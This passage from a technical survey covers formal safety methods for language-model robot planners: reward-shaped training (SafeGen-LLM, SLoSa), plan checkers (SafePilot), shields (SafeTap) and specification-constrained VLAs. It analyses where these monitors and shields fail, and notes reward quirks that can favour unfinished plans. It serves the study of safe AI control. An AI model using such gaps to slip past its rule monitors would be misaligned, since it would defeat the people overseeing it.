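Rejected actions waste time, and some tasks fail because the planner never finds a permitted one. Besides filtering actions, an engineer can train the planner to propose fewer unsafe ones, using a formal checker to score its attempts. An early example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023), ranked a model's answers by how many driving rules they satisfied and trained the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to robot task planning with a more detailed score.

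### Planning problems with a rule added

The problems are written in a standard format called PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) explains the format using a delivery truck as an example. A domain file defines the types of objects, the relations between them and the actions. For each action, it states what the action requires (its preconditions) and what it changes (its effects). A task file lists the specific objects, the starting state and the goal. The domain file therefore contains the same information as the transition model $T$ that a monitor uses.

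A later version, PDDL3, adds constraints on the whole run. Its "sometime-before" constraint works like a weak until. For example, "block 1 must be on the table before block 2" is in effect $\neg\text{on table}(2)\;W\;\text{on table}(1)$.

| Domain | Task | Example of a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks with one arm | Put block 1 on the table before block 2 |
| Ferry | Carry cars between places | Visit certain places before delivering a car |
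| Grippers | Carry objects between rooms with two grippers | Never use a particular gripper |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | Tighten nut 1 before nut 2 |

Fan and colleagues generated 1,000 training problems for each domain. A conventional planner, OPTIC, solved them, and a checking program called VAL confirmed the solutions. The team used half the problems for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce correct plans, and the other half for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own plans and VAL grades them.

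In all of these problems, a plan that ignores the rule fails. A follow-up from the same group, *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), shows why this matters. After supervised training on problems without rules, 80% of the plans that reached the goal broke a rule. When half the training problems had a rule that changed the plan and half had one that didn't, the share was 5.4%. When every training problem had a plan-changing rule, it was 0.8%. The last two figures represent about six plans and one plan, so the difference could be due to chance.

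### How the checker grades a plan

Suppose block 1 sits on block 3 and block 2 sits on block 4. The goal is to have blocks 1 and 2 on the table, and the rule is that block 1 must get there first. The shortest correct plan has four steps. These are the rewards for five possible answers, calculated from SafeGen-LLM's published settings:

| Answer | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lift 1, put down 1, lift 2, put down 2 | Success | $1$ |
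| Lift 1, put down 1 | Half the goal is unmet | $-0.4 + 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = -0.25$ |
| Lift 1, lift 2 | Step 2 is impossible because the hand is full | $-0.6 + 0.3 \times \tfrac{2}{4} = -0.45$ |
| Lift 2, put down 2, lift 1, put down 1 | Step 2 breaks the rule | $-0.9 + 0.3 \times \tfrac{2}{4} = -0.75$ |
| A paragraph of explanation | Not a plan | $-1$ |

The fourth answer reaches the goal but gets a lower reward than an answer that stops halfway. Within each kind of failure, the reward rises with progress. For an unmet goal, progress is the share of goal conditions that hold at the end. For the other two kinds of failure, it is the step at which the plan fails, divided by the length of the reference plan. If the divisor were the length of the model's own plan, the model could raise its score by writing shorter plans.

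The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares plans for the same problem. The model writes eight, and each plan's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j$$

Training makes plans with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If the five answers above formed a group, their average would be $-0.29$. The rule-breaking plan would have an advantage of $-0.46$ and the unfinished one $+0.04$, so training would make stopping halfway slightly more likely. As the model writes more successful plans, the average rises and this effect disappears.

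Fan and colleagues state that a more severe kind of failure always earns less, but their printed ranges for impossible actions ($-0.6$ to $-0.3$) and unmet goals ($-0.4$ to $-0.1$) overlap. The overlap doesn't affect safety violations, which never earn more than $-0.6$. SLoSa reverses part of this order by giving an impossible plan less than an unsafe one. For a planner that runs without a checker, SafeGen-LLM's order seems better, because a robot usually fails at an impossible action but can carry out an unsafe one.

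### Results on new problems

The test set has 50 new problems per domain. The table gives averages over the four domains for two models, which the team stored at reduced precision to save memory.

| Model | Training | Success | Broke a rule | Impossible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Supervised only | 72% | 6.5% | 18% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Supervised, then GRPO | 85.5% | 2% | 11% |
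| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | Supervised only | 87% | 4% | 8% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | Supervised, then GRPO | 95.5% | 0.5% | 4% |

Before training, neither model solved more than 2% of the problems in any domain, mostly because their plans were in the wrong format or included impossible actions. A third model, Mistral-7B, was trained only on Blocksworld and solved 82% of the problems there.

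According to the abstract, SafeGen-LLM outperforms "frontier proprietary baselines", but the only outside model in this test was the small GPT-5 Nano, which solved 18% of the Blocksworld problems, 20% of Ferry and 94% of Grippers. GPT-5.2 appears only in a separate speed test, where it solved all 96 of the much larger problems.

SLoSa includes stronger competitors on a similar test. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 26.5% of the problems and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 31%, against 70.5% to 76% for three small trained models. Almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were impossible actions, and only 0.5% of its plans broke a rule. Every model had to write its plan without reasoning first, which is not how people normally use the large ones. The comparison is relevant to a robot that has to plan on its own small computer, but it doesn't show that the trained models plan better than a large model that reasons first.

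OPTIC, a conventional planner, had also solved every problem in SafeGen-LLM's test set, so it would have scored 100%. The case for using a language model therefore depends on handling larger problems and more flexible input. In the speed test, OPTIC solved only 46% of the Blocksworld problems and 65% of the Grippers problems within five minutes. But those problems were too large for the trained models, so Fan and colleagues used GPT-5.2 instead.

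The evidence on flexible input is better. The 14-billion-parameter model trained only on PDDL3, yet it solved 92.5% of the problems when they were written in JSON, a common data format, and 84% when they were written in English. With English input, its safety violations rose from one in 200 plans to eight in 200. A program wrote the English from templates, so a nurse's own wording would probably cause more errors.

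### New problems in familiar domains

Fan and colleagues call one of their tests "cross-domain", but the models had trained on all four domains in it.

| What is new to the planner | Evidence in *SafeGen-LLM* |
|---|---|
| Starting positions and goals | 95.5% success |
| Input format | 92.5% for JSON, 84% for English |
| A kind of rule absent from training | No test |
| A domain absent from training | No test |

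Even the new problems may closely resemble the old ones. The Spanner problems have two or three spanners, two nuts, and three or four locations. If only the positions of the spanners vary, as in the usual version of this domain, there are 116 possible layouts, so the training problems probably included most of the test problems. This may help explain the 100% score.

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, ran the missing test, though without safety rules. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on ten domains, including Blocksworld, Ferry and Spanner. It solved 82.9% of new problems in those domains and none of 500 problems in two others. The score in the new domains stayed at zero after reinforcement learning with feedback from VAL. The model mostly wrote possible actions there, but its plans looped without reaching the goal. It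 also depended heavily on wording. When the researchers retrained it with arbitrary names for all actions and objects, its score in one familiar domain fell from 98% to zero.

A larger model might transfer better, and two new domains are a small sample. But of the planners discussed here, only SELP's kept some benefit from training on another robot's tasks, and its decoder was still blocking unsafe actions. Xu and colleagues trained a separate SLoSa planner for each of two household simulators. A hospital should therefore expect to retrain such a planner for a robot with different actions.

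General-purpose models are more promising for new domains. Corrêa and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 360 planning problems in which random strings replaced every meaningful name. It solved 231, and the best conventional planner solved 234. The model recognised some of the domains from their structure, but it also did well on those it didn't recognise.

### Adding SafePilot

The trained planner still produced nine bad plans out of 200. Eight contained an impossible action and one broke a safety rule, and nothing in the planner would have stopped a robot from attempting them. *SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) describes a framework that can catch such plans. Like RoboGuard, it checks a complete plan before the robot moves. As in Safety Chip, a language model translates the rules, an expert reviews the formulas, and the planner gets an explanation of each violation. SafePilot also accepts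 rules in first-order logic, and after a violation the planner writes a whole new plan.

In one example, a driver has to reach cities F and G, and must visit C and D before G. GPT-4o's first route skips D. SafePilot sends the route back with the rule it broke, and GPT-4o's second route includes D. In tests with 50 Blocksworld problems, explanations of this kind led to noticeably more valid plans than only reporting that the plan was invalid. Safety Chip's experiments did not include this comparison.

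SafePilot checks whole plans because a step-by-step monitor like Safety Chip's can accept a series of safe steps that leaves the robot unable to reach the goal. If the planner starts again before the robot has moved, it can discard those steps. But the plan can't take into account anything the robot sees on the way.

SafePilot guarantees that any plan it releases satisfies the formulas, but it may not release one. When Fan and colleagues added it to the trained 14-billion-parameter planner, the success rate rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. On the five test problems that still failed, the robot would have received no plan instead of a bad one.

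Training also greatly reduces the number of plans that have to be checked. With SafePilot, the untrained model averaged 4.13 attempts per problem and succeeded on 25%, while the trained one averaged 1.16 attempts. The untrained model therefore needed about 14 times as many attempts per accepted plan. This comparison overstates the benefit of training, because the untrained model often couldn't write a plan in the right format. SLoSa's tests with Llama measured the two training stages separately. After supervised training, the planner used 1.74 attempts and 2,180 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem. Reinforcement learning reduced this to 1.50 attempts and 1,783 tokens, or 18% fewer tokens.

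The guarantee covers the plan, not the robot's movements. In SLoSa's test on a small robot arm, the checker accepted 19 of 30 plans from the fully trained planner, but five of those failed because the arm placed a block badly or couldn't reach high enough. The checker couldn't catch these failures because the domain file describes "stack" as an action that always works.

### Whether better planners still need a monitor

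Planners have improved quickly. Of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 problems, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. But these problems had no added safety rules, and rules still cause difficulty. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without help, succeeded 97% of the time on average on four sets of standard planning tasks. When Huang, Mohan and colleagues added a one-sentence constraint to other planning problems in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), the same model's performance fell by around 30%, and weaker models' performance often fell by half.

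Even a planner that rarely breaks rules is hard to certify by testing. If a robot ran 20 errands a day and 0.5% of its plans broke a rule, as in SafeGen-LLM's best result, it would break one about every ten days. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, an engineer would need about 30,000 independent test plans with no violations. A new building or set of rules could require another 30,000. The monitor's proof still holds when a better planner is used, and checking a finished plan takes almost no computation compared with writing it.

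The advantage of training is that the robot abandons fewer tasks. Training is worthwhile for a robot that does the same kind of work for years, but a rule added after training needs a monitor. Combining the two doesn't help if both use the same faulty formula, because the planner learns to satisfy it and the monitor detects no violation.

As planners improve, a monitor will reject fewer plans, and each rejection will become more informative. GPT-4 broke rules on nearly every errand, so nobody could have investigated every rejection. If a monitor rejects one plan a week, a person can check each time whether the planner made a mistake or the formula forbids something it shouldn't.

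## SafeTap: replacing unsafe commands on a four-legged robot

Suppose a hospital robot has to fetch linen from the far end of a short corridor, whose only door leads back to the ward. So that the robot doesn't block the corridor for long, it must never spend four steps in a row there:

$$G\,\neg(c \wedge Xc \wedge XXc \wedge XXXc)$$

Here $c$ means "the robot is in the corridor". The robot enters the near end, goes on to the far end and comes back to the near end. The monitor accepts all three steps. Then a nurse closes the door. The robot can now only wait or turn back, and both actions break the rule because either would be its fourth step in the corridor.

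The automaton doesn't detect this in advance. It counts steps in the corridor, and after three it is still not in a dead state, because a trace that continued in the ward would satisfy the formula. Whether the robot can reach the ward depends on the door, which the formula doesn't include. To foresee the trap, an engineer needs a model of the building and of what other people might do in it.

### Working backwards from the trap

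One can treat the corridor as a game between the robot and the nurse. On each turn the nurse opens or closes the door, and then the robot waits or moves to a neighbouring place. The robot loses if it ever breaks the rule. Software lists the losing states, then repeatedly adds every state from which the nurse can force the robot into a listed state.

| Round | States added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
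| 0 | Fourth step in the corridor | The robot has broken the rule |
| 1 | Third step, at either end | From the far end, the robot can't reach the ward in one move. At the near end, the nurse can close the door |
| 2 | Second step, at either end | For the same reasons, the nurse can force a third step |
| 3 | First step, at the near end | The nurse can close the door and force a second step |
| 4 | None | In the ward, the robot can simply wait |

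In general, let a state $s$ combine the physical situation with the automaton state, and let $T(s,e,a)$ be the state that follows when the environment does $e$ and the robot does $a$. If $D_0$ contains the states that break a rule, each round computes

$$D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{\, s : \text{for some } e \text{ and every } a,\; T(s,e,a) \in D_i \,\}$$

until nothing changes. The remaining states form the winning region $W$, in which the robot can stay safe whatever the environment does. A shield permits the actions

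$$\{\, a : T(s,e,a) \in W \,\}$$

For a robot in $W$, this set always contains at least one action, because the search would have put on the list any state where a move by the environment could leave the robot with no way to stay in $W$. The monitor's proof does not include this argument.

In this example, the winning region contains only the ward, so the shield would stop the robot at the door. This is correct, because a nurse who kept the door closed would trap the robot, but it would prevent any linen from being delivered. The engineer could add an assumption, such as that the door never stays closed for two turns in a row, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption being true. The shield would let the robot into the near end but not the far end, because the trip back could still take a fourth step. With this assumption and a limit of four steps, the shield would permit the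 whole errand.

The engineer could also estimate how often people close the door. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes shields that permit an action if the risk of breaking a rule within a set number of steps can still stay below a limit. The total risk can exceed this limit. In one example, a risky action ends badly 10% of the time, and the limit is 10% over four steps. The shield permits the risky action at every step because the agent could avoid it from then on. An agent that takes it all four times fails 34% of the time.

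### Replacing an action instead of rejecting it

Shields were originally a safeguard for computer hardware. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed them for circuits too complex to verify, such as a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller must never show green to both roads, and it must turn both lights red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A shield replaces a wrong output immediately and otherwise leaves the controller's outputs unchanged. It can't halt the controller, as Schneider's mechanisms would, or request another output, as Safety Chip's monitor does, because traffic lights have to show something at every moment.

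Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. In one example, a 100-litre water tank has a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. While it is open, up to two litres flow in each second, and none may flow out. The shield therefore does not let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, even though the overflow would come only seconds later.

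Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to connect a shield. It can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe. SELP's decoder works much like the first method, except that it uses only the automaton. The second method, like Safety Chip, needs only the planner's output.

Rejecting an action leaves the decision to the planner, which has information about the task. But the planner must then be queried again, and a trotting robot can't pause with two feet in the air to wait for the answer. Replacing the action supplies a safe command at once, but the shield computes that command from the rules alone. In *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024), one robot must never turn left twice in a row. If it tries, the shield may turn it right instead, which obeys the rule but sends the robot the wrong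 way.

The shield can choose a better replacement if the planner ranks several actions, since it can then use the highest-ranked safe one. For numerical commands, the shield can pick the safe value closest to the original, so that a speed of 5 becomes 3 instead of 0. In Rodríguez and colleagues' tests on 13 specifications, finding the closest value took 0.17 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.16 for an arbitrary safe value.

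### Commands as bit fields

SafeTap applies a shield to a four-legged robot that takes conversational commands. It is based on *SayTap* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 turned a command into a pattern of ones and zeros showing when each foot should touch the ground. A separately trained controller converted the pattern into joint movements 50 times a second. When someone told the physical robot "Good news, we are going to a picnic!", it jumped up and down. It would have done the same on a wet floor, because neither GPT-4 nor the controller received information about the ground.

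Rodríguez and Sánchez encode each command in 17 bits and each set of sensor readings in 20.

| Command | Bits | Sensor readings | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feet on the ground, now and next | 8 | Ground: flat, rocky, slippery or soft | 2 |
| Gait: walk, trot, pace or gallop | 2 | Slope | 5 |
| Speed, from 0 to 15 | 4 | Closeness of obstacles | 4 |
| Turn | 1 | Wind | 4 |
| Crouch | 1 | Battery | 4 |
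| Jump | 1 | Outside disturbance, such as a push | 1 |

The rules are LTL formulas in which comparisons take the place of atomic propositions. For example:

$$G(\text{ground} = \text{slippery} \rightarrow \text{speed} \leq 3)$$

$$G(\text{slope} > 8 \rightarrow \text{gait} \neq \text{gallop})$$

$$G(\text{battery} < 2 \rightarrow \neg\text{jump})$$

Other formulas specify assumptions about the surroundings, such as that the slope changes by at most two levels per step. Software computes the shield in advance and stores it as a state machine.

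While the robot is moving, a language model translates each command into bits, and the shield looks up whether the rules permit that command under the current readings. If not, the shield substitutes a permitted command. Another language model explains the change to the user, and to the planner if that is also a language model. Rodríguez and Sánchez used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for translation, explanation and planning.

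The formulas printed in the paper barely use a shield's ability to plan ahead. Walking slowly without jumping satisfies every formula that restricts the robot, whatever the sensor readings, so the shield has no dead ends to avoid. This is only because the formulas apply to commands. A commanded speed can drop from 12 to 3 in a single 20-millisecond step, which is faster than a robot can actually slow down.

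Suppose the robot can slow down by at most two levels per step, and the ground can become slippery at any moment. The robot could then never exceed a speed of 5 if it had to be moving at 3 or less on the first slippery step. A shield with a model of braking would compute this limit by working backwards. With the slippery-ground rule as printed, the shield permits a speed of 15 until the robot is already on slippery ground.

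### Tests in simulation

Rodríguez and Sánchez ran 120 random scenarios on each of four simulated robots, which differed in stability, top speed and permitted gait changes. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds of simulated time, and the ground changed about 50 times.

| Source of the commands | Violations without the shield | Violations with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 495 | 0 |
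| A language-model planner | 560 | 0 |
| The same planner, given explanations | 356 | 0 |

Violations fell from about one per run without the shield to zero with it. As with Safety Chip's 100% result, this is unsurprising because the test uses the shield's own rules and sensor values. The simulated slope also changes by at most two levels per step, as assumed in the shield's design. The result doesn't show that the rules prevent a robot from falling.

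A count of falls or stumbles would be better evidence of that. In a separate test, the paper reports an average of 26 "instability events" per robot without the shield, but gives no figure for robots with the shield. There was also no hardware test, though Rodríguez and Sánchez say they are working on one and expect difficulties with noisy sensors, the physics of feet touching the ground and readings that don't fit neatly into the bit fields.

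The separate test used odd commands, such as "Show us how nervous you are", in 40 scenarios per robot. The translator always produced a valid command. There were 123 violations without the shield and none with it. The average speed fell 35% with the shield, from 10.95 to 7.08, though the rules are meant to cause some slowing. However, the shield changed about 7% of commands, which would be roughly 11,300 changes over 160,000 steps, or about 90 times the number of violations without it.

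Part of the difference may come from counting a long violation only once. The way the software builds the shield may also contribute. Rodríguez and colleagues warn that a shield based on a single winning strategy can override safe actions, because it requires the robot's actions to satisfy the same comparisons as the strategy's. For example, if the strategy keeps the speed at 3 or less even on flat ground, the shield would replace a speed of 8 there, although no rule forbids it. A shield based on the whole winning region avoids this but takes longer to compute. SafeTap's software produces a single controller and uses its output for corrections, so it may also override safe actions.

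The speed figures are also hard to reconcile. If speed is measured on the command's scale of 0 to 15, even changing 7% of commands from full speed to a standstill would lower the average by only about 1, but the reported fall is almost 4. Either the corrections also affected later commands, or the two figures measure different things.

### Explanations after the fact

In longer runs of 10,000 steps, explanations reduced the planner's repeated unsafe proposals by 59%, from an average of 42 per robot to 17. In the main test, all unsafe proposals fell by 36%, from 560 to 356. The figure of 356 appears in the column without a shield, where there would be no corrections to explain, so it presumably counts what the planner proposed before the shield intervened.

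Safety Chip had already used explanations for replanning, but its robot waits until the planner finds a permitted action. In SafeTap, the robot has already carried out the replacement command, so a poor explanation doesn't delay the robot, though the planner may repeat its mistake.

The test doesn't show how much the explanations matter, because no planner was told only that its command had been changed. A language model also writes the explanations, and it could name the wrong cause. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an alternative in which software derives small decision trees from the shield to show which actions the shield allows and why it blocks the others.

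### A language model in four milliseconds

The robot's control loop allows 20 milliseconds per step. According to the paper, the shield takes about 0.1 milliseconds and Claude Sonnet 4.5's translation takes 3.6. The shield's time is plausible for a table look-up, but 3.6 milliseconds is far too short for a call to a large online model. In SELP's tests, GPT-4 took more than two seconds to write a plan.

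The most likely explanation is that the figure is an average over all steps, most of which involved no call. Over 1,000 steps, 3.6 milliseconds per step adds up to 3.6 seconds, enough for a few calls per run. This would also fit the tests in which a person controlled the robot, since nobody can give 50 commands a second. But the paper describes a new command and a new translation at every step, and a system that worked this way would miss its deadline by a wide margin.

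A sensible design for a real robot would have the language model set a command every few seconds and the shield recheck it 50 times a second. Tang and colleagues also separate the language model from the fast controller. If the robot trotted from carpet onto wet tiles between two commands, the shield would lower the commanded speed at the next step. A monitor that checked each command only when it arrived would miss the change.

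### The cost of computing a shield

A shield runs quickly but can take extremely long to compute. The backward search takes time proportional to the size of the game, as Könighofer and colleagues explain, but the game can be enormous. In the worst case, the time needed to compute a controller from an LTL formula grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length, and no algorithm can avoid this for all formulas. Each extra sensor bit also doubles the number of possible readings. SafeTap's 37 bits allow $2^{37}$ combinations of reading and command at every step, or about 137 billion.

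The software doesn't have to list them all, because only the comparisons in the rules matter. For the slippery-ground rule, the 16 speeds reduce to two groups, up to 3 and above 3. Rodríguez and colleagues use the same method for integers of any size. The computing time therefore depends mainly on the number of different comparisons and how the rules combine them. The SafeTap paper doesn't report how many rules its shield enforces, how large the state machine is or how long it took to compute, so it gives little idea of how well the method would scale to more rules.

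Worst-case figures can also overstate the actual running time. Bloem and colleagues' method has to track every correct output the circuit might have given instead of a wrong one. Its worst-case time includes the factor $2^{2|R|}$, where $|R|$ is the number of states in the combined automaton for the rules. Ten rules with two states each could give 1,024 states and a factor of $2^{2048}$, which would make the computation infeasible. Yet the shield for the traffic lights took a fraction of a second to compute.

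Shields avoid some of the computation by leaving most decisions to the planner. Rodríguez and Sánchez considered computing the robot's whole controller from the rules, but concluded that the controller would be too cautious, too simplified or too large, because no small model can represent uneven ground and slipping feet.

A full model of a household would be harder still. The average home in Safety Chip's tests has 105 objects. If each could be in just two conditions, the model would have about $4 \times 10^{31}$ states. Current methods can handle billions, according to Könighofer and colleagues, so an engineer has to leave out whatever doesn't affect the rules. The corridor game needs the robot's position, the door and a count of steps, but not the contents of the linen cupboard. If the engineer leaves out something that does matter, such as a second person who can block the way, the robot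 may end up outside the winning region and need a fallback, such as braking.

SafeTap's rules refer to kinds of ground instead of particular rooms, so the same shield could work in any building where the sensors classify the floor correctly. For a two-legged robot, Rodríguez and Sánchez expect to redefine the fields for foot contact, gait and stability and then compute a new shield with the same software. The corridor shield is much less portable. It would have to be recomputed for a longer corridor, a second door or staff who leave the door closed for longer, although the automaton for "never four steps in a row" would work unchanged in another hospital.

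## Policies that output motions instead of named actions

A monitor can reject "walk to lab" because the planner picks from a list of named actions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) instead takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motions, such as a series of target angles for the joints of a robot arm. The same motion can be harmless over an empty table and knock over a glass on a crowded one, so to enforce a rule, an engineer has to state it in terms of measurements and predict where each motion leads.

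### Measuring how well a robot keeps a rule

Signal temporal logic (STL) builds formulas from comparisons such as "the robot is more than half a metre from the vase". Its operators have time windows, so $G_{[0,4]}$ means "at every step from 0 to 4" and $F_{[0,4]}$ means "at one or more steps from 0 to 4". Each formula also has a numerical score, called its robustness $\rho$, which is positive if a trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it.

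| Formula | Robustness at time $t$ |
|---|---|
| $\mu(x) > 0$ | $\mu(x_t)$ |
| $\neg\varphi$ | $-\rho(\varphi, t)$ |
| $\varphi \wedge \psi$ | the smaller of $\rho(\varphi, t)$ and $\rho(\psi, t)$ |
| $\varphi \vee \psi$ | the larger of the two |
| $G_{[a,b]}\varphi$ | the smallest $\rho(\varphi, t')$ for $t'$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |
| $F_{[a,b]}\varphi$ | the largest $\rho(\varphi, t')$ for the same $t'$ |

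Suppose a vase stands at (0, 0) and a charging dock at (0.8, 0.6), with distances in metres. The robot must stay more than 0.5 m from the vase and come within 0.2 m of the dock by step 4:

$$G_{[0,4]}(\text{dist}_{\text{vase}} > 0.5) \;\wedge\; F_{[0,4]}(\text{dist}_{\text{dock}} < 0.2)$$

| Step | Position | Distance to vase | $\text{dist}_{\text{vase}} - 0.5$ | $0.2 - \text{dist}_{\text{dock}}$ |
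|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 | 0.50 | −1.40 |
| 1 | (−0.25, 0.6) | 0.65 | 0.15 | −0.85 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.60 |
| 3 | (0.25, 0.6) | 0.65 | 0.15 | −0.35 |
| 4 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

"Always" takes the smallest number in the fourth column, 0.10. "Eventually" takes the largest in the fifth, 0.20. "And" takes the smaller of the two, so $\rho = 0.10$. If the robot had been 0.45 m from the vase at step 2, $\rho$ would have been −0.05.

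This margin means that the robot kept the rule as long as every measured position is wrong by less than 10 cm, which plain LTL cannot express. However, the score covers only the sampled steps. Without the sample at step 2, it would have been 0.15, even though the robot passed just as close to the vase. If a formula mixes distances and temperatures, the score also depends on the units chosen for each.

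### Looking further than one step

SELP's decoder can check "Goto A" by looking up a name. To apply a rule about the robot's position to an output such as "turn left 30 degrees", the software first has to simulate the motion with a model of how the robot moves, as *Constrained Decoding for Robot Foundation Models* explains. The paper's system, SafeDec, simulates each candidate motion while the robot's model is choosing one. *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (2025) introduced the method for navigation.

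SafeDec scores a candidate by the next state it leads to. This works for "never" rules but not for deadlines. If a robot must reach a charger within 60 steps and is still 25 steps away after 40, it can no longer arrive in time, even though no single state has broken the rule.

*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) solves this by looking ahead to the deadline. The method first uses a floor plan of the house to train a backup policy, a small controller that only has to satisfy the formula. At each step, the software simulates each candidate action followed by the backup policy until the deadline. It sets $J(a) = 1$ if the complete trajectory, including the part already travelled, has positive robustness, and $J(a) = 0$ otherwise.

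The software then looks for new action probabilities $\pi$ that stay as close as possible to the model's own, $\pi_{\text{FM}}$:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{FM}}(a)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a \pi(a)\,J(a) = 1$$

The first sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The constraint puts all the probability on the set $S$ of actions with $J(a) = 1$. Let $Z$ be the total probability that the model gave to $S$. The solution is

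$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{FM}}(a)}{Z} \;\text{ for } a \in S, \qquad \pi^*(a) = 0 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

To see why, note that every $\pi$ that meets the constraint satisfies

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{FM}}) = \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \log\frac{1}{Z}$$

and the first term on the right is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. This is the same rescaling that SELP uses, so the new part of the method is the test that decides which actions belong to $S$.

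The remaining term, $\log(1/Z)$, measures how much the method alters the model's choice. It is zero if every action passes, 0.11 if the passing actions had 90% of the probability, and 1.39 if they had 25%. The passing actions keep their relative odds. But the change is minimal only at each step, and many small changes can take the robot far from the route it would otherwise have chosen.

The proof resembles the monitor's but establishes a stronger claim, that at every step the backup policy could still satisfy the formula from where the robot is. The backup policy's next action therefore always passes the test, so the robot never runs out of permitted actions. The proof assumes that the backup policy can satisfy the formula from the starting position, that the robot moves exactly as predicted, and that nothing else in the house moves. It would not cover the nurse who closes the corridor door,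 so an engineer needs a shield for that case. If a prediction fails and no action passes, the software follows the backup policy without a guarantee.

### What the deadline costs

Yüksel and Aksaray tested the method in AI2-THOR with three navigation models: SPOC (unrelated to Kim and colleagues' benchmark of the same name), PoliFormer and FLaRe. The instruction was to find a laptop, and the formula also required the robot to visit three regions within 180 steps and avoid the forbidden ones. The researchers trained the backup policy in two ways and ran each combination 200 times.

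| Method | Formula satisfied | SPOC found the laptop | PoliFormer found it | FLaRe found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | 0% | 81.5% | 100% | 100% |
| First backup policy ("funnel") | 100% | 71.5% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| Second backup policy (TGPO) | 100% | 59.0% | 85.0% | 95.5% |

The zeros mean little, because the unmodified models received no information about the three regions. The 100% follows from the proof, since the simulated robot moves as predicted. The loss in task performance is the more useful result, and it depends on both the model and the backup policy. Yüksel and Aksaray suggest that the second backup policy is more cautious, so fewer actions pass the test. An action fails the test whenever that policy can't recover from it, even if another controller could.

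These models also choose from a short list of actions, which move the robot 20 cm forward or back or turn it by 6 or 30 degrees. The robot's position varies almost continuously, but its actions are discrete, so the test does not show that the method works for a VLA that outputs joint angles.

Using a physical robot would introduce prediction errors. The test accepts any positive robustness, including a path that clears a forbidden region by a millimetre. An engineer could require a margin of 10 cm instead, but the test would then reject more actions. A new formula or floor plan generally requires a new backup policy, but no change to the large model.

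### Giving the model the formula

A different approach is to give the model the formula as an input and train it to comply. *Logically Constrained Robotics Transformers for Enhanced Perception-Action Planning* (Kapoor, Vemprala and Kapoor, 2024) is an early example, using a transformer that predicts a robot's path on a flat map. On three formulas, the share of paths that complied rose from 14% to 26%, from 41% to 75% and from 46% to 71%. The abstract's "74.3 % higher" is the average relative gain; the average absolute gain is about 24 percentage points. Compliance fell when the formula named regions that differed from those in training.

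*Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to $\pi_{0.5}$, a widely used VLA, and tests it on a simulated quadcopter in warehouses. A small network processes the formula's structure as a graph and passes the result to the VLA along with the images and the instruction. Training first teaches the model to imitate flights that satisfied their formulas, then to prefer those flights over similar ones that did not.

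| Formulas in the test | Satisfied, model without the formula | Satisfied, Logic-VLA | Task success, model without the formula | Task success, Logic-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 41.3% | 82.0% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| Familiar structure, new numbers | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% | 92.2% |
| New structure | 56.8% | 82.0% | 89.3% | 87.5% |

The new structures were easier to begin with, since the model without the formula satisfied more of them by accident. So although the model with the formula scored 82.0% on both sets, its gain was 40.7 points on formulas seen in training and 25.2 on new structures. The formulas are also simple, since they only compare the drone's coordinates with fixed limits, and none concerns a person or a moving object.

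Training the model to maximise robustness directly worked less well. In the stronger of two versions, the drone satisfied 78.8% of the formulas seen in training but completed only 45.0% of its tasks. This kind of training rewards a drone for flying far below a height limit, even though it only needs to stay under it.

Logic-VLA needs no list of actions and doesn't have to simulate the drone's motion during flight. But nothing stops the drone from breaking the rule, and it did so in about one run in five. In the worst run with familiar formulas, robustness was −1.62, presumably in metres. An engineer could add a filter to catch the remaining violations, as Fan and colleagues did with SafePilot, but each motion would again have to be predicted.

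### SafeManip: rules for a robot's hands

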